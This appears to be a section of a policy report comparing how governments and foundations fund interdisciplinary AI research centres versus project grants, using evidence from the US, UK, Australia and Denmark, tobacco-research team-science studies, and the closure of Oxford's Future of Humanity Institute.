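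In April 2026 the administration proposed cutting TRAILS's two funders, NSF by 54% and NIST by 28% (APS News, 2026). Congress rejected a similar cut to NSF the year before and may do so again. But Granted found in September that NSF had no new competition open for AI institutes, so an institute that fails to win renewal can't simply reapply as a new applicant. Daumé's team said at the start that it would look for other money to continue beyond the award, according to TRAILS's *With NSF Support, A Group of Tech and Policy Experts Team Up*.

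### Britain's leadership teams

Britain has two national programmes on responsible AI, and in both a university team has the job of leading the field as well as doing research. Responsible AI UK, which the computer scientist Gopal Ramchurn leads from the University of Southampton, started in 2023 with £31 million from UKRI. It regrants part of this money to projects at other universities through its own funding calls. BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) is smaller and comes from the humanities. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who studies how people deal with data and AI systems, lead it from the University of Edinburgh.

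The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), part of UKRI, ran the call that led to BRAID. The call is unusual because AHRC was mostly choosing people. *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, published by UKRI in 2022, offered £3.5 million over three years. The director had to spend at least three days a week on the job, and two people could share the post. Applicants could come from any discipline, but at least half of the proposal had to fall within AHRC's remit.

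AHRC said that one person was unlikely to have all the skills it wanted, so it set most of its requirements for the team as a whole. Together, the members needed credibility where the humanities, social science and technical subjects meet, detailed knowledge of AI ethics in research, policy and industry, and a record of running complex programmes on time and within budget. They also had to explain how they would reconcile the different goals and working speeds of universities, firms and government. A philosopher who had never managed a large grant would have needed a colleague who had. An engineer without that experience would also have needed someone to bring the work within AHRC's remit. A funder that lists only disciplines can easily end up with a team of subject experts who cannot run the programme.

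AHRC required every bid to include the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that works on data and AI, as an outside partner. At least £288,000 a year was reserved for the institute, in total about a quarter of the £3.5 million. It would help choose the programme's themes and design its later calls. This was real co-design with a paid partner outside the universities, though that partner was also a research organisation. AHRC asked bidders to plan for engaging the public and small firms but gave neither a comparable role.

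The arrangement also gave the Ada Lovelace Institute a lot of power over who won. Applicants needed a letter of support from the institute, and one of its representatives then took part in the panel. This made sense because the partnership would fail if the two sides couldn't work together, but it might have discouraged researchers who had publicly criticised the institute from applying.

The leadership team had limited control over onward grants. AHRC planned about 20 fellowships, each pairing an academic with an organisation outside academia, and about five "demonstrators", which would put ethics researchers inside technical teams. The director and the Ada Lovelace Institute would shape these calls with AHRC, but AHRC kept the budget for them. This is a reasonable compromise for public money, because people who know the field decide what it needs, while civil servants can still stop a director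 from favouring friends.

The timetable was also short. Full proposals were due on 26 July 2022, and the programme had to start by 14 November with the named staff available from the first day. But applicants had to arrange the partnership by mid-June, which favoured people the institute already knew.

As in the American call, the government had its own aims for the research. AHRC's expected outcomes included more public trust and acceptance of AI, and faster adoption. Elsewhere in the call, AHRC asked for trust "where it is justified", which is a better aim. A director could cite that qualification to defend a finding that the public was right to be suspicious of some use of AI.

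### Australia's centre on automated decisions

The Australian Research Council funds one of the largest interdisciplinary centres on AI and society, although Bromham and colleagues' study found that its reviewers were less likely to fund interdisciplinary proposals. The Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society began in 2020 with about A$32 million from the council over seven years. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts it, and eight other Australian universities run local branches. Its director, Julian Thomas, is a media scholar. The centre has studied automated decisions in news and media, transport, health and social services.

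Social services were an obvious choice because the Australian government's Robodebt scheme had automatically averaged people's incomes and demanded repayment of welfare debts that many of them did not owe. Understanding that failure takes both a lawyer to explain why it was illegal and someone who understands the data to see why the averages were wrong for people with irregular work.

The council's grant comes to about A$4.6 million a year, or roughly A$500,000 for each university if they shared it equally. The universities and outside partners also contribute money and staff time. These contributions make the centre larger and give each node's host university a reason to care about it. They also make the centre harder to run, because a university that contributes will expect some of the posts and projects.

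The council reads its centres' annual reports and reviews each centre partway through its term. A centre cannot renew its grant at the end of seven years, but its members can bid for a new one in open competition, usually with a changed topic and team. The rule is harsher than NSF's but clearer, and staff know from the first day when the funding will end. Seven years is also long enough for a doctoral student who joins in the second or third year to finish while the centre still exists.

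### Mixed money in Denmark and Manchester

Denmark's Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence is less dependent on any one budget because the public Danish National Research Foundation funds it jointly with four private foundations. One of these, the Carlsberg Foundation, is also paying for the new centre in Aarhus. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, another of the four, the partners have set aside more than 350 million kroner (about €47 million) over 13 years. Its own share is 54 million kroner, or about 15%. The centre opened in March 2022 in the University of Copenhagen's computer science department, and four other universities take part.

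Thirteen years is longer than any other term here, and covers at least three Danish parliamentary terms. A new government that lost interest could not easily withdraw the private money. A centre with five funders may have to satisfy all of them, but the security is probably worth it. NSF has tried something similar for single themes. In a later call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, the Simons Foundation offered up to $20 million towards institutes it would fund jointly with NSF.

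The Danish centre's funding is a better model than its mix of disciplines. Its purpose is fundamental research and the use of AI in fields such as health, energy and climate. This work fits naturally in a computer science department. It may benefit society a great deal, but it is different from studying how AI affects people. A government that wanted to fund 13 years of work on AI and the courts could copy the centre's funding structure, but would have to design the rest of the centre itself.

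In November 2026 GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency, and universities in Greater Manchester announced a centre to study how people and AI can work together, including in relation to the future of work and national security (University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*). The Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART) brings together researchers from the University of Manchester, Salford and Manchester Metropolitan, and has national partners such as the Alan Turing Institute (Telecompaper's *GCHQ, Greater Manchester universities launch human-AI research centre*). N8 Research Partnership's *The North West Partnership for Security and Trust* describes GCHQ's existing partnership with these three universities and Lancaster as a way to work on difficult security problems across disciplines.

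The outside partner is a government agency that will use the results, which should make the research questions practical. An intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to believe an AI system's summary knows things about trust that a survey of students would miss. But secrecy can restrict what researchers publish. Tech Nation's *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* advertises posts in Manchester whose holders need the government sponsor's approval to publish in journals, and some of their work may be classified. The advertisement does not mention CHART, which may set different terms. If CHART's terms are similar, a young researcher could do excellent work there but have little to show the next employer.

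### Why a government might prefer projects

Britain's AISI used its Alignment Project to make separate grants rather than found a centre, although the project's £27 million was more than NSF and NIST gave TRAILS. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and partners that joined later added £12 million. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and first funded 60 of them, about one in 13. Those grants could have averaged at most £450,000 if they had used the whole £27 million, and AISI planned a second round for the following summer.

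With project grants, AISI can fund researchers where they already work. One winner, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Two other winners, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, are testing a method from physics that could make the results of AI training easier to predict. No single university employs all these people, and few of them would move to a new centre in the UK.

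The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also used project grants for research closer to law and society. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, it announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications. UKRI bodies ran the review, with over 150 outside reviewers and an expert panel, and AISI made the final selection. Several grants cross disciplines. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on how AI should handle hard choices, where neither option is better. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, won a grant with a partner firm to study AI in high-hazard industries. Because it leads the project, the regulator has more say over the research question than most of the university centres' outside partners.

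| Scheme | Sum | Years | Lead body | Disciplines | Renewal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAILS (US) | $20 million | 5, from 2023 | University of Maryland | Computer science, engineering, law, policy, social sciences | Possible by competitive review, never promised |
| BRAID leadership award (UK) | £3.5 million, plus a budget AHRC held for onward grants | 3 in the first call | University of Edinburgh, with the Ada Lovelace Institute | At least half humanities, with social science and technical subjects | No promise; the director was to help AHRC seek longer funding |
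| Responsible AI UK | £31 million | Fixed term, from 2023 | University of Southampton | Computer science with social sciences, law and others | No automatic renewal |
| Automated Decision-Making and Society (Australia) | About A$32 million, plus contributions | 7, from 2020 | RMIT University | Humanities, social sciences, law, computer science | None; members can bid for a new centre |
| Pioneer Centre for AI (Denmark) | Over DKK 350 million | 13, from 2022 | University of Copenhagen | Mainly computer science, with fields that apply it | One long allocation from the start |
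| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million | In rounds, from 2025 | AISI | Mathematics, economics, cognitive science, computer science | Further rounds, open to new applicants |

AISI has an advantage over most funders of centres because it is already a lasting research organisation, with permanent staff who know the subject, follow the results and decide what to ask next. A university centre would have duplicated some of that. NSF does not do its own research on trustworthy AI, so it has to pay for a team elsewhere if it wants one to stay with the problem for five years.

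Funding projects in rounds also suits a subject that changes fast. If a line of research looks hopeless by next summer, AISI can leave it out of the next call, whereas NSF is committed to a theme it wrote in 2021. Co-funders can join between rounds, as several did. A minister can also save money by cancelling a future round without closing anything, while ending a centre means redundancies and public criticism from its director. This makes project funding convenient for governments but less secure for researchers. It might still be better for the public than a five-year institute that starts losing its staff in the fourth year.

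The drawback is that AISI decides what counts as an alignment problem before anyone applies. A lawyer who suspects the real difficulty is who is liable for a misaligned system, or a union that wants to know who can switch it off, would struggle to turn that into an application without some paid time with the engineers first.

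## Do centres achieve more than the same money spent on separate projects?

Most of the direct evidence comes from outside AI, mainly from health research and engineering. In the best comparison, centres started slowly and then published more than projects funded by individual grants, but the centres also had money for things those grants didn't cover.

In 2025 the National Academies judged the science of team science, which studies how scientists work together, "not yet well developed", and found that much of the evidence for its recommended practices was "anecdotal or correlational". One reason is that studying a research team properly requires recruiting every member and following them for years, and scientists are busy and sometimes doubt that surveys and interviews are worth their time. Funders also pay for teams much more readily than for research on teams. Many of the field's recommendations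 therefore come from studies of other kinds of team, such as those in companies or the armed forces.

### Tobacco centres and individual grants

In 1999 the US National Cancer Institute launched its Transdisciplinary Tobacco Use Research Centers, because tobacco researchers were increasingly keeping to their own disciplines and breakthroughs seemed to be getting rarer. Each centre had to run at least three projects, each about the size of an ordinary individual grant. It also had to train researchers, pay for pilot studies, set up shared services such as statistics, and collaborate with the other centres. The institute encouraged the centres to work with community organisations and policymakers but didn't require it, so by the OECD's definition the programme was interdisciplinary rather than transdisciplinary.

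*Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) compares six of these centres, followed for ten years, with two groups of individual grants on similar topics. Tobacco scientists helped to choose the groups. The centres ran 39 projects, 33 lasting five years and six lasting ten. One comparison group had 21 ten-year grants. The other had 39 grants, mostly of five years, that matched the centre projects in length and timing. Hall and colleagues recorded the number of papers from each grant, the number of authors on each paper, and the impact factor of the journals, which is roughly how often other researchers cite an average article there.

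| | Centres | Ten-year grants | Mostly five-year grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 39 | 21 | 39 |
| Papers in year 2 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Papers in year 3 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Total papers after 10 years | 579 | 359 | 251 |
| Average papers per project per year | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| Average coauthors per paper | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Projects with no papers at all | 1 | 0 | 10 |

After two years the six centres had published only eight papers between them. Hall and colleagues think this was partly because the centres had to set up training programmes, shared services and rules for collaborating before much research could start. Their researchers also needed a common language and a way to combine their methods. Data from the first three years show conflicts, unproductive meetings and staff turnover. The centres may also have been slower because junior researchers led a larger share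 of their projects. Assistant professors led 10 of the 39 centre projects and 9 of the 60 individual grants, though the mix of ranks did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The centres published more than either comparison group in the third year, and by the fifth their running total had passed that of the ten-year grants. By the end they had published more than twice as many papers as the shorter grants and 61% more than the ten-year grants. Hall and colleagues give the gap with the ten-year grants as about 40%, apparently because they measured it as a share of the centres' own total. All three groups published in about equally prestigious journals.

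However, a centre project produced no more papers than a ten-year grant. The 39 centre projects total 225 years of work, and the 21 ten-year grants total 210. At 1.66 papers a year, the centre projects would account for roughly 370 of the centres' 579 papers, about as many as the ten-year grants produced. The other 200 or so came from the pilot studies, the shared services and the collaborations between centres. Nearly all of the centres' lead over the ten-year grants therefore came from activities for which the centres had extra money.

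Hall and colleagues did not compare costs, but their figures give a rough break-even point. The centres published about 2.6 papers for each year of project work, and the ten-year grants about 1.7. If a year of project work cost the same in centres and grants, the centres produced more papers per dollar than the ten-year grants only if their extra activities raised their costs by less than about half. They would have produced more per dollar than the shorter grants even if those activities had doubled their costs.

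The ten-year grants are probably a fairer comparison for the centres than the five-year grants. A grant usually lasts ten years because reviewers have renewed it, and they tend to renew grants that have already produced papers. Hall and colleagues chose centres with ten years of continuous funding, so the centres had passed a similar test, which many of the five-year grants had not.

The centres' steadier output may be a more important result than the total. A quarter of the shorter grants published nothing, compared with only one centre project. Centres had to present their progress at meetings twice a year and go through site visits and a formal midterm review, so a project making no progress would have been hard to hide. But the individual grants included the most prolific projects. One investigator held two of the ten-year grants, which averaged 8.8 and 6.3 papers a year, and without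 them that group's average falls from 1.70 to 1.09. A funder like Open Philanthropy, which expects a few big successes to make up for many failures, might therefore prefer the individual grants.

Several members of the research team, including Hall, worked at the National Cancer Institute, which paid for both the centres and the study. The institute's *Studying Team Science* lists the comparison among its evaluations of the programme. These ties are a reason for some caution, though Hall and colleagues published the figures that weaken the case for centres along with those that support it.

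### Disciplines and distance

Centres often bring together several disciplines and several universities, and both can make research harder. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler tried to separate the two effects in a 2005 study of 62 collaborations funded by NSF. Projects whose leaders came from many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with leaders from fewer disciplines, but projects led from many universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes.

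In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied a larger group of 491 NSF collaborations and again found that those with more universities produced less new knowledge, fewer tools and less student training. These collaborations also did less to coordinate their work, such as agreeing who was responsible for each task and passing on what they had learned. In their analysis, this weaker coordination explained the poorer results. A collaboration across several universities might therefore do well if someone had the time to run it.

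These studies are correlational, and a project may involve six universities because its problem is unusually hard. They also date from before video calls became routine. But distance probably still matters. The National Academies describe research on ideas for improving the business submitted by more than 48,000 IT professionals at a firm in India. When the staff moved from the office to their homes, the average quality of the ideas fell. When they later split their time between the two, the number of ideas fell as well. Despite the distance, collaborations between universities had by 2018 grown faster than other kinds of research team, according to *The Science of Team Science*, a review published that year by Hall and colleagues.

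This weakens the case for some of the AI programmes more than others. The AI Welfare State cluster in Sweden spreads its grant over seven universities, which leaves little money for coordination unless the universities add their own. Cummings and Kiesler's evidence suggests that the Atlanta network's project manager and the managing directors that NSF requires at its AI institutes are worth paying for.

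### What mixing disciplines costs a researcher

Even if a mix of disciplines doesn't harm a project, it may slow down the people who work on it. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), a draft of a 2017 journal article, examined 854 scientists at 52 American university centres, who had published about 32,000 articles. The centres, which NSF and industry funded jointly, worked on subjects such as civil engineering and architectural science.

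Leahey and colleagues scored each article by the subjects of the works it cited:

score = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of an article's references that belong to subject *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of subjects *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pair of subjects, including each subject paired with itself. If half of an article's references are to sociology and half to anthropology, and the similarity of the two subjects is 0.8, the article scores only 0.1. If the second subject is instead optics, whose similarity to sociology is 0.1, the score rises to 0.45. Citing a closely related subject therefore raises the score only slightly. The average score in the sample was 0.62.

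A scientist whose average interdisciplinarity score was 0.1 higher published about 7.7% fewer papers over a career, but each paper received about 6.9% more citations, so the total number of citations would be about the same. The results also varied more, with more papers that did very well and more that other researchers ignored. The same scientists published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the drop in output doesn't just reflect the kind of person who chooses such work.

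These findings are consistent with the 2005 result on disciplines. Cummings and Kiesler asked about a range of outcomes, while Leahey and colleagues counted papers, and a project can train students and build useful tools even if its members publish less.

Most of the delay occurs before anyone submits a paper. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017), a blog post about the published article, identifies planning and carrying out the research as the biggest hurdle, mainly because of trouble with understanding and communication. Leahey and colleagues also quote researchers who trained in a second field after getting tenure in their first. One, who had to move between political philosophy and mathematics, called it "a bit of a stretch of the brain".

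If this is right, better peer review would help less than its supporters hope, at least once a team has its grant. Funding for the early stages, such as the Volkswagen Foundation's planning grants, might help more. Young researchers may also take a risk by joining a centre, because hiring committees can count their papers immediately but may have to wait years for the citations.

The study shows that centres don't remove the drawback of mixing disciplines, but it can't show whether they reduce it, because all 854 scientists belonged to centres. Which centre a scientist belonged to made little difference, since only about a tenth of the variation in a test for clustering was between centres.

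### Later studies of university centres

Centres seem to change whom people work with. *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* is a case study of the US National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis, which brings mathematicians and biologists together. Academics who joined it collaborated significantly more afterwards and published moderately more in fields that were new to them. This gives some reason to hope that a centre could get lawyers and computer scientists to write together, but the study covers only one centre, and both of its disciplines are sciences.

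In *Integrated clinical research ensembles*, a study of medical research teams, members published more almost as soon as their teams formed, without the delay seen in the tobacco centres. This is probably because the teams had to compete for their grants, so they had done the slow early work of meeting, agreeing on a medical need and writing a proposal before the funding started. The tobacco centres had also written proposals, but they then had to build whole organisations. A funder could get some of this benefit by choosing teams that have already worked together, though it would then get fewer new combinations of people.

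Averages across centres may also hide big differences in how they work. Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland compared several interdisciplinary centres. At one that studied the environment, researchers pooled knowledge from many fields to find new ways of framing a problem. At another, which studied premature birth, the leaders carried knowledge between groups. Evidence that one kind of centre works may therefore not apply to another.

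Much of the research also measures only what is easy to count. *Superstars in the making* (Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues, 2018) noted that earlier studies had mostly dealt with publications and grants. It also examined contact with the media and private industry, which universities often set up such centres to increase. *Using bibliometrics to evaluate outcomes and influence of translational biomedical research centers* (Bragg, Marchand and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a single brain-research centre by the 157 papers that credited its grant between 2015 and 2020. Such a count shows that the centre was active and which topics it worked on, but not whether separate grants would have led to more or fewer papers.

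### What AI centres have measured

Most public figures on AI centres are of this kind, such as the reports and official citations that CSET, the centre at Georgetown, has counted. Open Philanthropy's forecast for the Berkeley centre is harder to dismiss because it was made before the results, but it covered the centre's size and reputation, not its research.

Comparing the cost per publication of CSET, a large centre, with that of FLI's competition, which mostly paid for projects, shows almost nothing about whether centres are better value. If CSET spent its first $55 million evenly, it had used about $27 million after two and a half years, or roughly $230,000 for each of the 120 or so reports it had published by then. FLI awarded about $7 million, or $163,000 for each of the 43 papers it counted. But CSET's reports are meant for officials, while FLI's papers went through academic peer review.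 Many FLI grants were too small to employ a graduate student, so other funders had probably paid part of the cost of those papers. FLI's total also includes a grant it made to a centre.

NSF's yearly reviews and the Australian Research Council's midway reviews can identify a failing centre. Either agency would also have to track comparable projects to learn what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The National Cancer Institute could make its comparison fairly cheaply because a national database already linked papers to grants.

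### Why a fair comparison is hard

Strong teams win centre grants, so if a centre's members publish more than other academics, the funder may have chosen them because they were already publishing more. The tobacco study matched projects by topic and length, and checked how senior their leaders were, but it couldn't match them by talent or ambition.

A funder could partly solve this problem by following the teams that only just missed out. The nine teams whose full proposals the Volkswagen Foundation turned down in the second round of its AI programme are a much better comparison group than academics in general. But with so few teams the result would be rough, and it would show only what a large grant adds compared with no grant. To find out whether a centre achieves more than separate projects, a funder would have to do something universities would dislike: take bids of similar quality, give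 some of the teams a centre grant, and split the same amount among separate projects by the other teams, preferably choosing by lot who gets which.

Deciding what to count is also difficult. Citations measure the attention of other researchers, but an AI-and-society centre often aims to influence courts or parliaments. If a legal scholar's memo persuades a committee to drop a bad clause from an AI liability bill, the memo may never be cited, and the committee may not say where it got the idea. *Evaluating transdisciplinary science*, a paper by the tobacco centres' evaluators, proposed a framework for judging such centres that included their effects on public policy, but the later comparison with individual grants covered only papers, authors and journals.

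Much of a centre's benefit may also leave with its staff. When a CSET researcher moves to the National Security Council, the government gains someone who understands AI, but counting papers makes the centre look less productive because it has lost an author. Evaluators can follow some trainees through their publications. *Academic influencers* traced 30,217 papers that credited training grants at American centres for research on turning laboratory findings into medical care. On average, other researchers cited these papers about twice as often as comparable papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. But the centres had presumably picked promising trainees, and the method misses anyone who stops publishing to become a regulator.

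The National Academies want evaluators to look at how well a team works together and what happens to its members, as well as what it produces. They also recommend that funders require every team to have an evaluation plan. An AI centre could do much of this evaluation cheaply by recording where each person worked before joining and after leaving, and by asking former staff a few years later whether they still use what they learned. This information is much harder to collect after a centre has closed.

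### From tobacco to AI

AI centres would probably start slowly, as the tobacco centres did. Any new centre has to hire people and teach them to understand one another, and a philosopher and a software engineer may well need longer for this than two health researchers. Regular meetings and a midway review should also help AI centres, since their value doesn't depend much on the topic.

The publication totals are a poor guide for AI-and-society centres. Tobacco researchers already had well-established journals, and the databases that Hall and colleagues used mainly cover medicine. A similar count for an AI centre would miss many law articles, philosophy books and computer science conference papers. Only one of the 39 centre projects was on policy, and most of the rest were clinical, laboratory or epidemiological studies. So the best available comparison of centres with projects includes hardly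 any of the work on law and government that AI-and-society centres are meant to do.

Delay is also a bigger problem for AI centres. A tobacco centre that spent two years getting organised could still study nicotine addiction in the third, because people were still smoking for much the same reasons. In that time, the systems an AI centre planned to study may have been replaced. But questions about who should pay for an AI agent's mistakes have lasted for more than ten years, so a slow start matters less for a centre that works on those.

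Funders also need to match their reviews to this timetable. The tobacco centres took until the fifth year to overtake the ten-year grants in total papers, but FLI's centre grant lasted only three years. In a review as early as the one UKRI planned for its two new AI labs, a funder can check whether a lab has hired good people and whether they are working together, but if it relies on counting papers, it could easily close a lab that was about to do well.

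## Where should a centre be housed, and who should control it?

A centre can survive its slow early years, win much larger grants and still close because its host won't let it use them. This is roughly what happened to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which studied humanity's long-term prospects and helped make AI risk an academic subject. When the university closed it on 16 April 2024, FHI had been under a hiring freeze for more than three years and hadn't spent a large part of its biggest grant. FHI belonged to a single faculty, and most of its troubles were connected to that.

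### From three researchers to 40 staff

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the money paid for FHI, initially for three years. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and made his case to the university. The new institute joined the same faculty, apparently because Bostrom worked there and not because anyone had compared possible hosts.

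At first the arrangement worked reasonably well. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and to pay them it had to do work that other academics recognised. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that it produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Anders Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires and stayed until the end. Until 2016 about 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford school that Martin had paid for, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Amlin wanted research on whether insurers were taking a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg thought this research was useful but didn't fit FHI very well.

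FHI's funding increased substantially after Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The European Research Council gave it €2 million, and more came from FLI's 2015 competition. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the second gift was the largest in the faculty's history. FHI grew to about 40 staff, with teams on AI governance and biological threats and a two-year programme for young researchers. Because Open Philanthropy's money was unrestricted, FHI no longer had to pay salaries by writing papers for insurers or journals, but those papers had been most of what it had in common with the rest of the faculty.

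### How the mismatch worked

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI also came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Some of the non-philosophers helped create a test of whether AI systems answer truthfully, which leading developers still use. Such work would probably do little for a philosopher's promotion, and a panel of philosophers might struggle to judge its quality. Sandberg found senior appointments "nearly impossible to arrange" if the candidate's discipline belonged to another faculty. FHI also had trouble hiring people without a conventional academic career, which is a serious problem for a centre that needs programmers and former officials.

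FHI wanted to change its topics every few years. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later with another ancient philosophy teacher. FHI gave its staff contracts of two or three years because it thought the university made dismissing anyone practically impossible. Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. If all 40 staff at the peak had been on such contracts, FHI would have had to fill between 9 and 14 posts a year to stay the same size. The faculty had to process these appointments, so FHI's own staffing policy created a lot of the work that it accused the faculty of doing too slowly.

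Grants were also slow to process. Carrick Flynn, a lawyer who worked in FHI's administration, needed 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He confirmed the figure in a comment on Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a forum post about Sandberg's report. At five minutes each, those emails would take nearly 26 hours. A grant ten times larger might not have needed many more emails, so procedures like this are hardest on a centre that relies on small grants.

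The delays probably did most harm during the Covid-19 pandemic. A philosopher writing a book can wait three months for a grant, but a forecast of the next wave may be worthless by then. Jan Kulveit had led a forecasting project in the first wave and wanted to extend it to the whole world so that it could warn of a second. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. But some of the money would have gone to software engineers from outside the university, and bureaucracy made the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

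In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The fundraising freeze mattered less than the hiring freeze, because FHI still had much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million but couldn't use it to grow without hiring. Staff contracts were short, so numbers soon fell, and by June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior administrative jobs and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty then lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

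### Two accounts of the closure

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and other restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". From 2022, FHI could not update its own website.

Others who had worked there put much of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed it in the early 2010s, then became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and predicted that Bostrom's handling of the relationship would prove the biggest single cause of the closure. When he arrived in 2011, FHI's staff considered the faculty's head of administration a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible. FHI had been skipping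 procedures, which left the administrator with extra work. Because Ó hÉigeartaigh left years before the freeze, his experience shows only that the relationship could be repaired at that time.

Most of FHI's known offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. After dealing with a problem like that, an administrator may well look harder at FHI's next request for ten new posts.

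Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom thought it well meant, but told Ough that it had set FHI back by about a year.

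Sandberg concedes part of the criticism, writing that FHI invested too little in university politics and misjudged how other parts of the university would take several of its messages. He recommends finding friendly people inside the host university who can explain each side to the other. He also thinks FHI somewhat failed to replace its informal structure as it grew. These admissions are fairly strong evidence because he otherwise defends the institute.

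But they are hard to reconcile with some of his other advice. He lists little hierarchy, very few planning meetings and little interest in organisational politics among the things that made FHI what it was. That can work for four people, but a centre with 40 staff needs somebody to deal with the host all the time. According to Flynn, FHI's administrators did this to the detriment of their health and families. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that FHI praised people for working absurd hours instead of fixing the cause.

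Oxford has said very little about the closure. It said in a statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research, and that it decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom reports that the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The faculty has never publicly explained the freeze, and its chair declined to speak to Ough. Almost all the detail therefore comes from people who worked at FHI, including its critics.

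Oxford's treatment of similar centres partly indicates how far each side was to blame. Its Faculty of Philosophy also houses the Institute for Ethics in AI, which launched in February 2021, during FHI's freeze. The faculty was evidently willing to take a donor's money for work on AI, so it probably objected to FHI, not to the subject. The Uehiro centre for practical ethics, which shared offices with FHI for years, has survived and is now an institute, according to the Humanities Division's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*.

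But the Global Priorities Institute, which the same faculty had housed since 2018, closed in July 2025. It studied how to do the most good, and Ough had described it as "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. The institute has not said why it closed, and the reason may have had nothing to do with the faculty, but evidently a centre can behave like a normal academic institute and still close.

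Both accounts are probably right in part. A philosophy faculty was likely to struggle with a large institute of non-philosophers, and FHI made this worse by treating the faculty as an obstacle. But the faculty alone could impose a freeze, and without knowing its reasons, we can't tell whether a more cooperative approach from FHI would have prevented one.

### Who could speak for the institute

FHI relied on Bostrom for authority as well as ideas. In January 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. He published the email with the apology because he had heard that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but according to Ough, the university refused to discuss this with them because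 it was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says it later told him that the email had played no part in FHI's closure.

Appointing a deputy with the power to act for FHI would have been a simple precaution, and useful even if the director had only fallen ill. Senior staff discussed letting Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive managed everything else. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but they were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. The talks with physics failed, and staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging them, though this is unconfirmed.

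FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. FHI's staff said this was badly received. Open Philanthropy probably had more influence in 2018, before it made the larger of its two grants. It could have asked then for a written agreement on who approved appointments, how long approval could take, and whether FHI could take unspent money to another host. A funder that asks for such terms after the university has accepted a grant can easily look like an outsider interfering.

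### Cambridge's joint institute

In November 2023, shortly before FHI closed, Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brings together the university's Leverhulme centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a newer body, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute describes its work as combining the arts and humanities with the social, natural, health and technical sciences.

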